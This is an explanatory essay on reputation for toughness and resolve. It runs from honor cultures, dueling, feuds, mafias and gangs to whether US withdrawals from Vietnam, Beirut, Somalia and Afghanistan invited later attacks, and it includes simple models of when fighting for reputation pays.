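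The claim about herding is the most disputed part of the theory. Rebekah Chu, Craig Rivera and Colin Loftin reexamined homicide in Southern counties in 2000 and found little support for it. Other researchers have long argued that poverty explains much of the South's violence. Evidence from the rest of the world is more favorable to the claim. *Herding, Warfare, and A Culture of Honor* finds that preindustrial societies that depended on herding put more emphasis on violence, punishment and revenge in their folklore. Ethnic groups descended from herders have more frequent conflicts today, and their members say they are more willing to take revenge. These findings link herding to revenge, but herders also tend to live in dry or mountainous places that are hard to govern, and weak government may be the more important cause.

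Norms like these can cause trouble when groups with different norms meet. *Culture Clash* compares groups that judge people by whether they punish wrongs with groups that judge them by whether they cooperate. Either kind of reputation can keep the peace within a group, but when a man hits back to show that he is reliable, people from another group may see only that he is dangerous.

### Why gentlemen fought duels

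Macnamara had no flock to protect, and London had courts, but he could lose his standing among other officers, which no court could restore.

The economists Douglas Allen and Clyde Reed argued in *The Duel of Honor* (2006) that dueling helped patrons identify loyal men. European governments used to fill offices through patronage and personal trust, and a patron could not easily tell who would be loyal. A man who expected to spend his life among the elite had a great deal to lose if it shut him out, so he would risk his life to stay in. A man who planned to take a bribe and disappear had no such reason to fight, so a gentleman who accepted a challenge showed that he meant to stay.

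The test worked only if it was dangerous enough to deter the second kind but not so dangerous that the first kind refused too. Allen and Reed think this explains some odd features of dueling. Smoothbore pistols made the outcome depend more on luck than on marksmanship, so a skilled cheat had little advantage. The Irish dueling code of 1777 forbade firing into the air, which would have made the test too easy.

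The same code also limited the killing. It required each man's second, the friend who managed the duel for him, to attempt a reconciliation, and it ended the duel for the day after any wound that made the hand shake. It discouraged challenges at night so that men had time to calm down. A writer named Gilchrist counted 172 duels in the reign of George III, in which 69 of the 344 duelists died and 96 were wounded. These numbers probably overstate the danger, since duels in which nobody was hurt were easier to keep secret.

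Both men in a duel kept their honor by turning up and standing still, so they could stop after one exchange of shots. Neither had to outlast the other, as he would in a war of attrition.

Critics of dueling saw it as a trap that killed useful men and proved nothing about who was right. Alexander Hamilton, the former treasury secretary, opposed it on moral and religious grounds, and his eldest son had died in a duel in 1801. He still accepted a challenge in 1804 from Aaron Burr, who killed him. Before the duel, Hamilton had written that if he defied public prejudice by refusing, he would probably be unable to do any good in future public crises.

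Hamilton's death fits both views. He risked his life because his public standing mattered so much to him, and Allen and Reed think duels were meant to reveal how much a man valued his standing. But Americans had already watched Hamilton in public life for almost thirty years, so they can't have learned much from the duel. The case for dueling is stronger for young men whom nobody knew, but it depends on duelists having been more trustworthy than men who refused, and there seems to be no evidence that they were.

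Laws against dueling had little effect for centuries, because juries kept acquitting men like Macnamara. Britain had more success by changing what it meant to refuse a duel. In 1844 the army revised its rules to state that honorable men could apologize for an offense and accept an apology. It also stopped paying pensions to the widows of officers who died in duels. British dueling more or less ended within a decade. Allen and Reed argue that dueling declined as governments began to hire on merit and no longer needed duels as a test. The timing doesn't fit Britain well, because it introduced competitive civil service examinations only in the 1850s and let officers buy their commissions until 1871.

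### How feuds stop

A duel usually ended the quarrel even if somebody died, because the dead man's family was not supposed to avenge him. In a feud, the family has to take revenge. The reputation belongs to the whole clan, so any of its men can be the next killer or victim, and a feud can continue for decades after the people who started it are dead.

In *Blood Revenge* (1984), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm reconstructed how feuds worked in nineteenth-century Montenegro. The tribes there herded animals in mountains that no state controlled. After a killing, the victim's clan could take revenge on almost any man in the killer's clan, though usually not on women or children. A clan that did not take revenge would be despised, and others might take its pastures.

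Boehm found that the clans fought deliberately, keeping count of the dead and wounded on each side. Both sides often wanted to stop well before they could, but whoever asked for peace first would look weak, the same problem Acheson and Kennan saw in Korea.

The Montenegrins dealt with this in stages. A clan would first agree to a short truce, for instance to let both sides bring in the harvest. The truce did not commit the clan to a settlement, and the pause in shooting gave people time to talk. Respected men from outside the quarrel then urged the clan that was owed blood to settle. It could refuse several times and finally give in to them instead of to its enemy.

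The two sides then chose judges, often 24 of them, who added up the losses. If one clan had lost four men and the other three, three deaths on each side canceled out and only the fourth required payment. Because taking money alone would have looked like selling a dead relative, the killer also had to humble himself in public. He crawled toward the victim's family with the murder weapon hanging from his neck until one of them raised him to his feet. Afterwards, the families often became godparents to each other's children.

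The settlement gave each clan something to be proud of, so neither had to be the one that gave in. The clan that had killed more people paid and humbled itself, but everyone knew it was ahead, while the other clan received the money and a public apology.

Settlements could fail, and one hot-headed young man could restart a feud. Feuding declined only after Prince Danilo, who ruled Montenegro in the 1850s, executed people who took revenge. His state removed one of the conditions that had made revenge worthwhile.

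### Mafias and street gangs

Even in countries with courts, criminals can't use them to settle disputes over illegal business. A drug dealer can't report a theft to the police or sue a supplier who cheats him.

Diego Gambetta, a sociologist, argued in *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993) that the Mafia's main business is selling protection. In one of his examples, a cattle breeder expects the butcher to cheat him and knows that the butcher expects the same of him, so they both pay a mafioso to guarantee the sale. The guarantee is worthless unless people believe he will punish a cheat, so a mafioso depends on his reputation for violence. But a man whom everyone fears seldom has to hurt anybody, for the same reason that a chain store with a tough reputation seldom has to fight a price war. Gambetta compares this reputation to a brand name, and points out that impostors try to exploit it.

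An established reputation doesn't prevent every war. In 1981 the Corleonesi, a faction from the town of Corleone, began killing the leading bosses of Palermo, and hundreds of people died in the next few years. The bosses were some of the most feared men in Sicily. Their reputations had deterred butchers and small-time thieves, but not rivals who thought they were strong enough to replace them.

Gambetta's later book *Codes of the Underworld* (2009) applies the idea to prisons. If prisoners fight to establish who is tough, they should fight most when nobody knows. He notes that young prisoners fight more than older ones. Women in British prisons also fought at least as often as men according to official records, although they had usually been less violent before they arrived. Women therefore had fewer scars and convictions to show, and might have had to prove themselves by fighting. (Age and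 sex affect fighting in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.)

Laboratory experiments also suggest that people have less reason to fight when they know who would win. In an experiment by Wojtek Przepiorka and colleagues, people played a version of the hawk-dove game repeatedly. When they could learn each other's record, a ranking emerged and conflict eventually declined. *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?* later tested one-shot conflicts in which one person could show signs of toughness that came from outside the conflict, and its results are consistent with the earlier experiment.

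Street gangs seem to have more trouble settling on a ranking. In *Murder by Structure* (2009), the sociologist Andrew Papachristos used police records of gang killings in Chicago to map which gangs killed members of which others. The pattern stayed fairly stable over several years, even as members died or went to prison, and gangs tended to retaliate against those that had killed their members. He concluded that murder spreads from gang to gang because each killing publicly challenges the victim's gang, which loses standing if it doesn't respond.

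The pattern Papachristos mapped resembles a Montenegrin feud, except that there are no judges. Gangs that retaliate might also be fighting over territory, or their members might want revenge for a friend. He later studied gangs in Chicago and Boston with David Hureau and Anthony Braga. They found that violence between two gangs was more likely if their territories were next to each other, and also if there had been violence between them before. We would expect earlier violence to have this effect if reputation matters, but also if members want revenge for a friend.

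## Did withdrawals from Vietnam, Beirut and Somalia invite later attacks?

The United States left Vietnam, Beirut, Somalia and Afghanistan, and within a few years of each departure a hostile government or group was on the attack somewhere. The world is violent enough that this would probably have been true even if the Americans had stayed. Many American officials and commentators, however, see these cases as examples of withdrawals inviting attacks, much as a gang worries that leaving one killing unanswered will invite another.

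A withdrawal caused a later attack only if the attacker noticed it, concluded from it that the United States was less likely to fight or to keep fighting, and would otherwise have held back. The last condition is the hardest to check. Suppose a government would gain 10 by seizing a neighbor's territory if nobody intervened, and lose 20 if the United States did. It should attack if it puts the chance of intervention below one in three. A withdrawal that lowers its estimate from 60 to 40 percent still leaves the risk too high for it to attack. If the estimate falls from 20 to 10 percent, the withdrawal isn't the cause, since the government would have attacked anyway. The withdrawal causes the attack only if it lowers the estimate from above one in three to below it, say from 40 to 30 percent.

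### The Soviet Union after Vietnam

A few days after Saigon fell in April 1975, Maxwell Taylor, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, lamented that the end of the war was "impairing our reputation for reliability," according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Events soon seemed to support his concern. Within a year, Cuban troops with Soviet weapons had helped a Marxist movement win power in Angola. In 1977 and 1978, the Soviets and Cubans helped Ethiopia's Marxist government drive out an invading Somali army, and in December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

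In *Peripheral Visions*, the political scientist Ted Hopf studied what Soviet leaders concluded from the American defeat in Vietnam and from later conflicts in the Third World. He rejected the idea that the United States had to fight in such places to deter Moscow. In the title of his chapter on Vietnam, he calls the war a crucial case for deterrence theory, "Which It Does Not Pass." The New Republic, citing Mercer, reports that Hopf's work suggests the Soviets were surprised that the United States had sacrificed so much for something marginal to its interests, and did not see the retreat as weakness.

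Hopf relied heavily on what Soviet leaders and commentators said in public, which may differ from what they believed. But we would expect Soviet propaganda to exaggerate American weakness, so the fact that he found so little of this strengthens his conclusion. His finding counts against Taylor's argument more than McNaughton's "good doctor" argument, since the Soviets did notice how much the United States had sacrificed.

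Moscow also had its own reasons for each intervention. In *Soviet Involvement in the Third World*, a study for the US Army, Dunn noted that the Soviet Union had been active in Third World politics for many years before these successes. It had supported the Angolan movement since the 1960s, and most of the Cuban troops went there after South Africa invaded. In Ethiopia, Washington had little reason to rescue the Somalis, who had started the war. In Afghanistan, the Soviets were trying to keep a neighboring Communist government from collapsing. They had refused its requests for troops in March 1979, partly because sending them would harm relations with Washington, so they evidently still cared how the Americans would react.

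Angola is the most doubtful of the three. In December 1975 the Senate voted to cut off covert aid to the factions fighting the Marxists, largely because senators feared another Vietnam. The vote made it clear that the United States would not fight in Angola, so no one needed to infer this from the fall of Saigon. *The Strategic Consequences of Military Quagmires* (Stapleton 2014) examines this kind of war-weariness, which can make a country less willing to use force after a long and frustrating war. Weariness from Vietnam probably did make Soviet gains in Angola easier, but years of fighting had caused it, so fighting longer would hardly have reduced it.

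After the United States withdrew from Vietnam, the Soviets did not move against Berlin or Western Europe, where American commitments were strongest, although the war had left American forces in poor condition. The Diplomat's *The Real Lesson of the Vietnam War* describes research by the historian Effie Pedaliu, who found that the fighting had made NATO allies doubt whether Washington could concentrate on defending them. According to Good Authority, the allies cheered the American withdrawal.

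The most alarming reaction came from North Korea. In April 1975, with Saigon about to fall, Kim Il Sung went to Beijing and declared that in a war his country would lose only the demarcation line and would gain reunification. China gave him no encouragement, American troops were still in South Korea, and he didn't invade. His opinion of American resolve may well have fallen that spring, but not by enough to make him attack.

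### Beirut and Saddam Hussein

On October 23, 1983, a truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen, most of them Marines, who were part of a peacekeeping force. President Reagan insisted that the force would stay, but in February 1984 he pulled it out. Lebanese militants with Iranian support went on attacking Americans, bombing the new embassy building that September and holding hostages for years. But they had also bombed the old embassy in April 1983, before there was any retreat to encourage them.

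The withdrawal made more of an impression on Saddam Hussein, the ruler of Iraq. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo quote him as saying that the United States had left Lebanon "immediately when some marines were killed." He thought this showed where the United States was vulnerable. In July 1990, eight days before he invaded Kuwait, he told the American ambassador that American society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle.

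Saddam therefore noticed and drew the conclusion that Schelling would have feared. But he might have invaded Kuwait anyway. Iraq had enormous debts from its war with Iran and accused Kuwait of driving down the price of oil. Washington had no treaty to defend Kuwait, and the American ambassador told him it took no position on the border dispute. His doubts about American resolve may better explain why he refused to leave over the next five months, while more than half a million American troops gathered nearby. If so, the retreat from Beirut helped cause a war by making a sincere American threat hard for him to believe.

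### Mogadishu and the ship that turned back

On October 3 and 4, 1993, militiamen in Mogadishu, Somalia, killed eighteen American soldiers during an American raid on a warlord's lieutenants. On October 7 President Clinton announced that he would send reinforcements but bring all the troops home by March 31, 1994, and they left on schedule.

On October 11 an American ship, the *Harlan County*, reached Port-au-Prince with about 200 lightly armed American and Canadian soldiers. They were there to help carry out an agreement to restore Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, whom the army had overthrown. A small crowd on the dock, some of them armed, shouted that they would make Haiti another Somalia. The ship left the next day.

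The link to the earlier event is hard to doubt here, because the attackers announced it. Haiti's military rulers would have obstructed the mission anyway, since Aristide's return would end their power. But they might not have relied on a crowd on a dock if they had expected the Americans to fight. They were emboldened by the American deaths in Somalia and Clinton's reaction to them, rather than by a completed withdrawal, since the troops had not yet left.

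The lesson also misled Haiti's rulers. They held on for another eleven months and agreed to give up power only in September 1994, when American paratroopers were already in the air. About 20,000 American troops then occupied the country.

### What bin Laden said, and whether he meant it

After two bombings of American targets in Saudi Arabia, the American defense secretary, William Perry, said the lesson was not to withdraw under terrorist attack. In August 1996 the founder of al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden (1996), responded in *Declaration of war against the Americans*. He asked where this courage had been in Beirut, or in Aden, where he said two explosions had made the Americans leave within a day. He wrote that the most disgraceful case was Somalia, where they "left the area carrying disappointment, humiliation, defeat and your dead with you." In 1998 he told ABC that the United States "rushed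 out of Somalia in shame and disgrace," as the 9/11 Commission's *The Foundation of the New Terrorism* recounts.

Although this looks like the damage to credibility that Schelling described, the passage comes from an appeal to young fighters, and recruiters call the enemy weak whether or not they believe it. Milestone Documents' *Osama bin Laden* explains that bin Laden wrote the declaration to persuade Muslims that the United States was their main enemy. He also had reason to exaggerate the victory in Somalia. He later claimed responsibility for the American deaths there, though others dispute that his men took part. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Al-Qa'ida's (Mis)Adventures in the Horn of Africa* concludes that al-Qaeda's efforts in Somalia largely failed because locals distrusted the foreigners and the clans had little to gain by joining them.

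Private letters are better evidence than public statements. The Washington Examiner's *What Newly Released al Qaeda Letters on Somalia/U.S. Withdrawal Tell Us* prints parts of a letter to al-Qaeda's men in Africa dated May 24, 1994, two months after the last American troops left Somalia. The author, who signed himself Abu al-Walid, admitted that "the Americans were not defeated militarily in Somalia," but thought they had never recovered from Vietnam and feared getting bogged down in a real war. He wrote that attacks in Mogadishu and Beirut had made them flee, so al-Qaeda should train for more attacks like these. The letter offered congratulations and was partly meant to raise spirits, but it also gave practical advice. So at least some people around bin Laden believed America was weak two years before he said so publicly.

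The scholar Nelly Lahoud studied about 6,000 pages of private papers that American forces took from bin Laden's house when they killed him in 2011. CBS News' *Documents reveal bin Laden's bid for American support* reports her finding that he expected the attacks of September 11, 2001 to set off protests like those against the Vietnam War, and the protesters to force their government to withdraw from Muslim countries. Instead, 88 percent of Americans approved of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001.

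Bin Laden was probably sincere in these papers. In the Hoover Institution's *Al-Qaeda's Afflictions* (2022), Lahoud says that a senior associate reminded him to destroy the correspondence, so he had no reason to write it for posterity. But he was out of contact with his associates until 2004, and the letters after that date show only how he remembered his reasons.

### Would bin Laden otherwise have held back?

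Bin Laden had been calling for attacks on the United States since 1992, according to the 9/11 Commission, which was before the battle of Mogadishu but after the withdrawal from Beirut. His grievances included the American troops in Saudi Arabia, sanctions on Iraq and American support for Israel. He would have had all of these grievances even if the United States had never sent troops to Somalia.

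The withdrawals more plausibly influenced what bin Laden hoped to achieve. Lahoud (2021), in *Bin Laden's Catastrophic Success*, writes that he wanted a "decisive blow" that would force American troops out of Muslim countries, so that his allies could fight the governments there on equal terms. Without the withdrawals from Beirut and Mogadishu, he might still have attacked Americans, but he would have had less reason to think that one enormous attack would make the troops leave.

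Informed Comment (2011) quotes a different account of bin Laden's aims from the journalist Abdel Bari Atwan, who visited him in 1996. Atwan recalled that bin Laden hoped to provoke the Americans into coming to the Middle East, where he could fight them on his own ground. The foreword to a West Point study by Vahid Brown and his colleagues describes a similar strategy of drawing in American ground troops to exhaust the United States' will. If this was the plan in 2001, a reputation for hitting back would have made the United States a better target. But the plan would have worked only if the Americans eventually tired of fighting and left.

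Even if the withdrawal from Somalia did encourage bin Laden, staying longer would not necessarily have discouraged him. He told ABC that the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan proved that a superpower could lose, although the Soviets had fought there for nine years. Abu al-Walid drew the same conclusion about the United States from Vietnam, where it had suffered far heavier losses than the Soviets did in Afghanistan. Neither man gave a superpower much credit for having fought hard before it left. Abu al-Walid also gave the United States little credit for winning, dismissing Grenada, Panama and the Gulf War as easy battles with guaranteed outcomes.

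Bin Laden's belief also survived nearly nine years of American fighting in Afghanistan. In 2010 he complained to an associate that American deaths there were tiny compared with those in Vietnam. He attributed the Americans' firmness to their circumstances and their retreats to their character, the reverse of what Mercer expected of opponents. A government can't easily regain its reputation with such an observer, because he learns from every withdrawal and from almost nothing else.

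### Kabul and the invasion of Ukraine

The Taliban took Kabul on August 15, 2021, as the last American troops were leaving Afghanistan. Russia invaded Ukraine six months later, on February 24, 2022. Senator Roger Wicker later claimed that Vladimir Putin had "decided the American star was fading" and so felt confident enough to attack.

The best recent evidence concerns general foreign opinion. Myrick and Marble (2026), in *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers*, used Gallup surveys that happened to be under way when Kabul fell on August 15, 2021. They compared 17,258 answers from 24 countries in the thirty days before and after that date. Approval of American leadership fell by 4.7 percentage points in their preferred model, which adjusts for existing trends and for respondents' country, age, gender and education. For comparison, approval had risen by about 12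 points when Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump that January. Approval of Russia and China did not rise after Kabul fell.

The withdrawal therefore hurt America's image. But people may disapprove of a government for incompetence and still expect it to fight for its allies. Myrick and Marble also describe survey experiments in which reminding South Koreans of the withdrawal made them more confident in American protection, if they also heard that it might free resources for East Asia. Americans in these experiments tended to expect damage to their credibility in Asia, but South Korean and Chinese respondents reported none. Americans may therefore overestimate the reputational gap *R* in the war of attrition.

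No public record shows how Putin weighed the fall of Kabul when he decided to invade Ukraine. Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, said in August 2021 that Washington would one day abandon its supporters in Ukraine too. RAND's *Afghanistan Withdrawal Says Little About U.S. Commitments Elsewhere* (2021) quotes a commentary in Chinese state media that called the withdrawal a heavy blow to American credibility. Both governments wanted America's partners to doubt its commitments, so these statements are weak evidence of what the governments themselves believed.

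The timing suggests that Putin would have invaded Ukraine even without the chaotic American withdrawal from Afghanistan. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014, while American troops were still fighting there. It massed forces near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, and in July Putin published an essay denying that Ukrainians were a separate people. The United States had by then announced its departure from Afghanistan, but the collapse that supposedly emboldened him had not yet happened. In December 2021 Biden said he was not considering sending American troops to fight for Ukraine, so Putin didn't need to infer this from the collapse in Afghanistan.

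The fall of Kabul could have misled Putin about how well governments fight when they depend on American support. The Afghan president fled and his army dissolved within days, and Putin seems to have expected much the same in Kyiv. If he drew that analogy, a longer American stay in Afghanistan would not necessarily have changed his conclusion.

Responsible Statecraft (2022) argued a year after the withdrawal from Afghanistan that the record showed the hawks had been "panicking over nothing." The war in Ukraine was by then more than six months old, so the argument depends on that war being unrelated to the withdrawal. The other attacks people feared did not come. China has not invaded Taiwan, and North Korea has not invaded the South. But such wars are rare in any five-year period, so their absence is only weak evidence that the withdrawal did no harm.

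### Why terrorists may care more than governments

All the attackers noticed the withdrawals, so the cases differ on the other two conditions:

| Withdrawal and later challenge | Did they infer weakness? | Would they otherwise have held back? |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam: Soviet interventions, 1975–79 | Little sign of it | Probably not |
| Beirut: Iraq's invasion of Kuwait | Yes | Unclear |
| Somalia: Haiti's rulers | Yes | Perhaps from confronting the ship |
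| Beirut and Somalia: al-Qaeda | Yes | Probably not from attacking, but perhaps from an attack as large as September 11 |
| Kabul: Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Unknown | Probably not |

Terrorist groups seem to have learned more from American withdrawals than rival great powers did. This makes sense because al-Qaeda could not defeat the American military and could succeed only if the Americans chose to leave, so their record of leaving was the most relevant thing to know about them. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had to predict whether the United States would fight over one particular place. The treaties, the troops already there and the place's importance to Washington were better evidence of that than the fall of Saigon.

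Saddam Hussein and the rulers of Haiti ran states, but like bin Laden, they were far weaker than the United States and hoped to make it give up by killing a few of its soldiers, or threatening to. An opponent's weakness may therefore matter more than whether it is a state. Withdrawing from a war with a weak opponent is most likely to encourage others who could win only by outlasting the United States, and these opponents are the least able to threaten its vital interests.

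## Is fighting for reputation a waste or a worthwhile investment?

Even if a withdrawal encourages a later attack, staying might have led to greater losses than the attack did. To judge whether a fight for reputation is worthwhile, we have to compare the losses it causes with those it prevents by deterring later challenges.

### What a fight has to prevent

Suppose a government can fight a war that costs 100 to keep something worth 10, or give it up peacefully. Fighting loses 90 if we count only the issue at stake. But fighting also makes a challenge less likely in every later year, and each challenge would cost the government 20. The government's yearly discount factor is 0.9, so a loss next year counts 0.9 times as much as the same loss today, and a loss the year after counts 0.81 times as much.

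These factors add up to 9, so preventing one challenge a year forever, starting next year, is worth 9 × 20 = 180. To make up for the 90, which is half of 180, the war must cut the yearly chance of a challenge by 50 percentage points, for example from 60 to 10 percent. A cut of 5 points is worth only 9.

In general, let *C* be the cost of the war, *V* the value of the issue, *L* the loss from each later challenge and δ the discount factor. Fighting pays if it cuts the yearly chance of a challenge by more than:

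(*C* − *V*)(1 − δ)/(*L*δ)

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Cut needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 50 points |
| The war costs 30 instead of 100 | 11 points |
| The issue is worth 60 instead of 10 | 22 points |
| Each later challenge costs 100 instead of 20 | 10 points |
| The discount factor is 0.95 instead of 0.9 | 24 points |
| The discount factor is 0.8 instead of 0.9 | Over 100 points, so fighting can't pay |
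| There are ten possible challengers instead of one | 5 points for each |
| The effect fades to nothing over ten years | Over 100 points at first, so fighting can't pay |

The last row matters a lot because the original example assumes observers remember the war forever. If the effect instead shrinks by a tenth of its original size each year, even a war that prevented an otherwise certain challenge next year would yield a benefit of only about 74. The row with ten challengers shows why a great power has more reason to fight for its reputation than a country with one hostile neighbor.

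The calculation also changes during a war. If the government has already spent 80 of the 100, only the last 20 counts, and the cut it needs falls to less than 6 points. But a government that keeps underestimating the remaining cost can conclude every year that continuing is worthwhile and end up spending far more than 100.

### Does fighting change what opponents expect?

Daryl Press thinks fighting for reputation does almost nothing to deter opponents, at least once a crisis has begun. In a passage that Dartmouth quotes, he argues that opponents believe a threat if the country making it has the power to carry it out and an interest in doing so, even if that country has bluffed before. He concludes that wars fought to look resolute have wasted a great deal of money and, "much worse, thousands of lives." If he is right, a government worried about Berlin should spend its money on troops there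 rather than on a war elsewhere.

Mercer sees a little more value in fighting. He compared how well deterrence theory and social psychology explained a series of crises before the First World War, and argued that people attribute behavior they dislike to character and behavior they like to circumstances. When an opponent stands firm, they therefore think it is resolute, but when it backs down, they attribute the retreat to its situation. This means a country can gain a reputation for resolve among its opponents by fighting, but doesn't lose one by backing down. Mercer adds that even victory doesn't guarantee such a reputation, particularly among observers who want to think the country is weak.

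In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo respond to Press that past behavior has already shaped a government's view of its opponent's interests before a crisis starts, so nobody needs to mention it later. They illustrate this with the Falklands. They note that Press accepted that this would count as an effect of reputation, but that his case studies mostly looked for leaders who cited earlier crises.

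Mercer's argument has a similar gap, because circumstances can last from one crisis to the next. If observers think a government backed down because its voters were tired of war, they are attributing the retreat to circumstances, as he predicts, but they may still expect the same voters to force another retreat next year.

These replies weaken the critics' evidence, but they don't show that reputation matters. If reputation works through assumptions that nobody writes down, its defenders can't expect to find much evidence in documents either, so they have to show what happened to countries that backed down.

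### What happened to countries that backed down

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used data on 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001. They counted a country as having backed down if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and gave this less weight each year until it counted for nothing after a decade. They chose this rate themselves, but other rates gave similar results. They looked only at later disputes that other countries started, because a government that has just lost face may pick a fight to recover it, which would make retreats look dangerous even if nobody else had noticed them.

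A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo first estimated that it was over two and a half times as likely, but the figure shrank once they accounted for some countries getting into more disputes of every kind. The link remained when they used a different list of crises, and when they compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times. Winning also seemed to help, since countries that had not won a fight in the past ten years were 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than those that had won one the year before. This result is less secure because it appears only after the adjustment for how many disputes a country gets into.

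Some of the danger comes from the opponent that won the concession. Even excluding challenges from that opponent, a country that had yielded was about 60 percent more likely to be challenged. This figure is more relevant to Schelling's argument that a retreat in one place encourages governments that had no part in it. A change of leader did not seem to remove the added risk.

The largest effect involved territory. A country that had backed down in a territorial dispute was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge the next year, while backing down over other issues had a much smaller and statistically uncertain effect on such challenges. This figure probably exaggerates the harm from yielding, because many of the countries in the comparison had no territory in dispute, and a country with a contested border can expect more challenges there whether or not it yields.

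All these figures are ratios, but the break-even calculation depends on the difference between two probabilities. Suppose a country normally faces a 5 percent chance of a challenge each year. If yielding doubles that to 10 percent, avoiding the increase is worth 9 in the example, against a net cost of 90. If winning a war also lowers the chance by a third, to 3.3 percent, the gap between yielding and winning is almost 7 points, worth 12. Doubling produces the 50-point gap needed to break even only if the country already faces a 50 percent chance of a challenge each year without yielding.

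A country with many rivals may have more reason to fight for its reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that reputation matters most for states with commitments in many places, such as the United States, because they can't put enough troops everywhere at once. Some governments seem to reason this way. Dafoe and colleagues describe research by Barbara Walter, who found that governments have more reason to resist one separatist group when many others might make demands. They also describe Todd Sechser's finding that states are more likely to resist threats from neighbors and from powerful or habitually aggressive opponents, whom they can expect to face again.

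The statistics don't show how losing a war affects a country's reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left lost wars out of their main measures because observers could interpret them in opposite ways. Egypt lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973 on the battlefield but gained politically, partly because it had shown it would attack a stronger opponent. McNaughton hoped that a long fight in Vietnam would have a similar effect even if it failed, and these results neither support nor refute that hope.

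### The challenges that never came

When a reputation for fighting deters every challenger, no crisis occurs for historians to study. They see the cases in which deterrence failed, so reputation looks less useful than it is.

The success rate of threats made in a crisis can be a misleading measure of what a reputation is worth. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) distinguishes general deterrence, which prevents a challenge, from immediate deterrence, which stops an attack after a challenge has begun. For example, two governments might each have 100 potential challengers. The first looks resolute, so only the 10 most determined challenge it. When it threatens to fight, 2 back off and 8 attack. The second looks weak, so 60 challenge it, many only to test it. When it unexpectedly threatens to fight, 36 back off and 24 attack. The resolute government's threats work only 20% of the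 time, compared with 60% for the other, but it faces a third as many attacks.

Anyone who studied only the crises would find that threats worked 20 percent of the time for the resolute government and 60 percent of the time for the weak-looking one, even though the resolute government suffered only a third as many attacks.

Fearon uses this reasoning to explain a long argument over how often deterrence works. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett examined 58 crises in which a state threatened to defend another country, and judged that the threat had succeeded in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only 10 of these cases as real tests and at most 2 as successes. They excluded many crises because one side or the other did not seem serious. The crises they kept were therefore more likely to involve challengers that had expected a believable threat and gone ahead anyway. Such challengers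 are hard to stop, so we should expect most threats against them to fail even if believable threats usually prevent challenges.

Press's evidence also comes from crises, and so does Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's. She found that American threats since the Second World War had succeeded no more often when the United States had carried out earlier ones. In War on the Rocks, she accepts that the American record probably influences how potential adversaries see the country, but denies that the United States has to intervene in one country to make its threats work against another. Her cases might miss an effect of reputation, because challenges that were deterred never became crises. That doesn't prove reputation has an effect, since her cases would include no deterred challenges whether or not it did.

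Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo avoid part of this problem by counting how often challenges begin, but governments also choose when to back down. If they mostly yield where they expect little harm, the recorded retreats understate the harm that retreating elsewhere would have done. If they yield because they are vulnerable in ways their neighbors can see, that vulnerability may cause the later challenges, and the figures would overstate the harm done by yielding. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo control for military capabilities, alliances and several other differences, but not for everything a hostile neighbor might notice. We don't know which bias is larger.

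### When observers already expect a fight

A fight changes beliefs only if observers were unsure whether it would happen. *Rational Deterrence in an Imperfect World* (Nalebuff, 1991) models this with a country deciding whether to intervene abroad. Everyone knows the value of intervening, *x*, but only the country knows its cost, *c*, which observers think is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The country wants them to think its cost is low, since a low cost makes it look readier to fight next time. Let *a* measure how much the country cares about their estimate.

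Countries with costs below some cutoff *c*\* intervene. Observers who see an intervention therefore put the cost at *c*\*/2 on average, and those who see none put it at (1 + *c*\*)/2. The two estimates always differ by 1/2, so intervening is worth *a*/2 more to the country's reputation than staying out, and the cutoff is:

*c*\* = *x* + *a*/2

If *a* is 0.4 and observers start with an estimate of 0.5, the results are:

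| Value of intervening | Chance of intervening | Estimated cost after intervening | Estimated cost after staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.95 |

In the middle row, countries with costs between 0.3 and 0.5 fight for something that is not worth the fight to them. In the bottom row, observers expect nearly everyone to intervene, so intervening barely improves a country's reputation, while staying out ruins it. In the top row, intervening impresses observers because few countries would do it, and staying out does almost no harm.

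So the same retreat can damage a government's reputation a little or a lot, depending on what the government has led others to expect. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the Senkaku islands, claimed by both Japan and China. If nobody thinks the American promise to defend Japan covers the islands, the United States would lose little credibility by leaving them undefended, but if others do think so, it would lose a lot. A president who announces that American credibility is at stake there may make this true.

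Intervening can even damage a country's reputation in Nalebuff's model. If observers expect every country to stay out, they can't use probability theory to judge one that intervenes, and they could take intervention as a sign of weakness. That would discourage every country from intervening, which would sustain the expectation. The expectation can't hold if the issue is valuable enough. When *a* is 0.5, for example, the most a country can lose from observers' interpretation is 0.25, so a country that would lose nothing else by intervening will do so if the issue is worth more than 0.25.

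### What fighting can cost a reputation

War also uses up money and soldiers that a government may need against the next challenger. In *Rational Appeasement*, Treisman (2004) argues that conceding to one challenger can therefore make a state better able to deter others. If a war makes a government look more resolute but also weakens its army, the two effects on later challengers may cancel out. And if even very resolute governments concede to save their strength, observers have no reason to treat a concession as a sign of weak resolve.

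A country that fights readily may also acquire a reputation it doesn't want. *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (Brutger and Kertzer, 2018) uses survey experiments to show that the public cares about the country's reputation but disagrees about what harms it. Hawks worry about looking inconsistent, while doves worry just as much about looking belligerent. The experiments tested citizens, not foreign governments, but studies by Huth and his coauthors found something similar between states. States that had made concessions in a crisis did worse against the same opponent later, and in many of these studies, states that had bullied the opponent did worse too.

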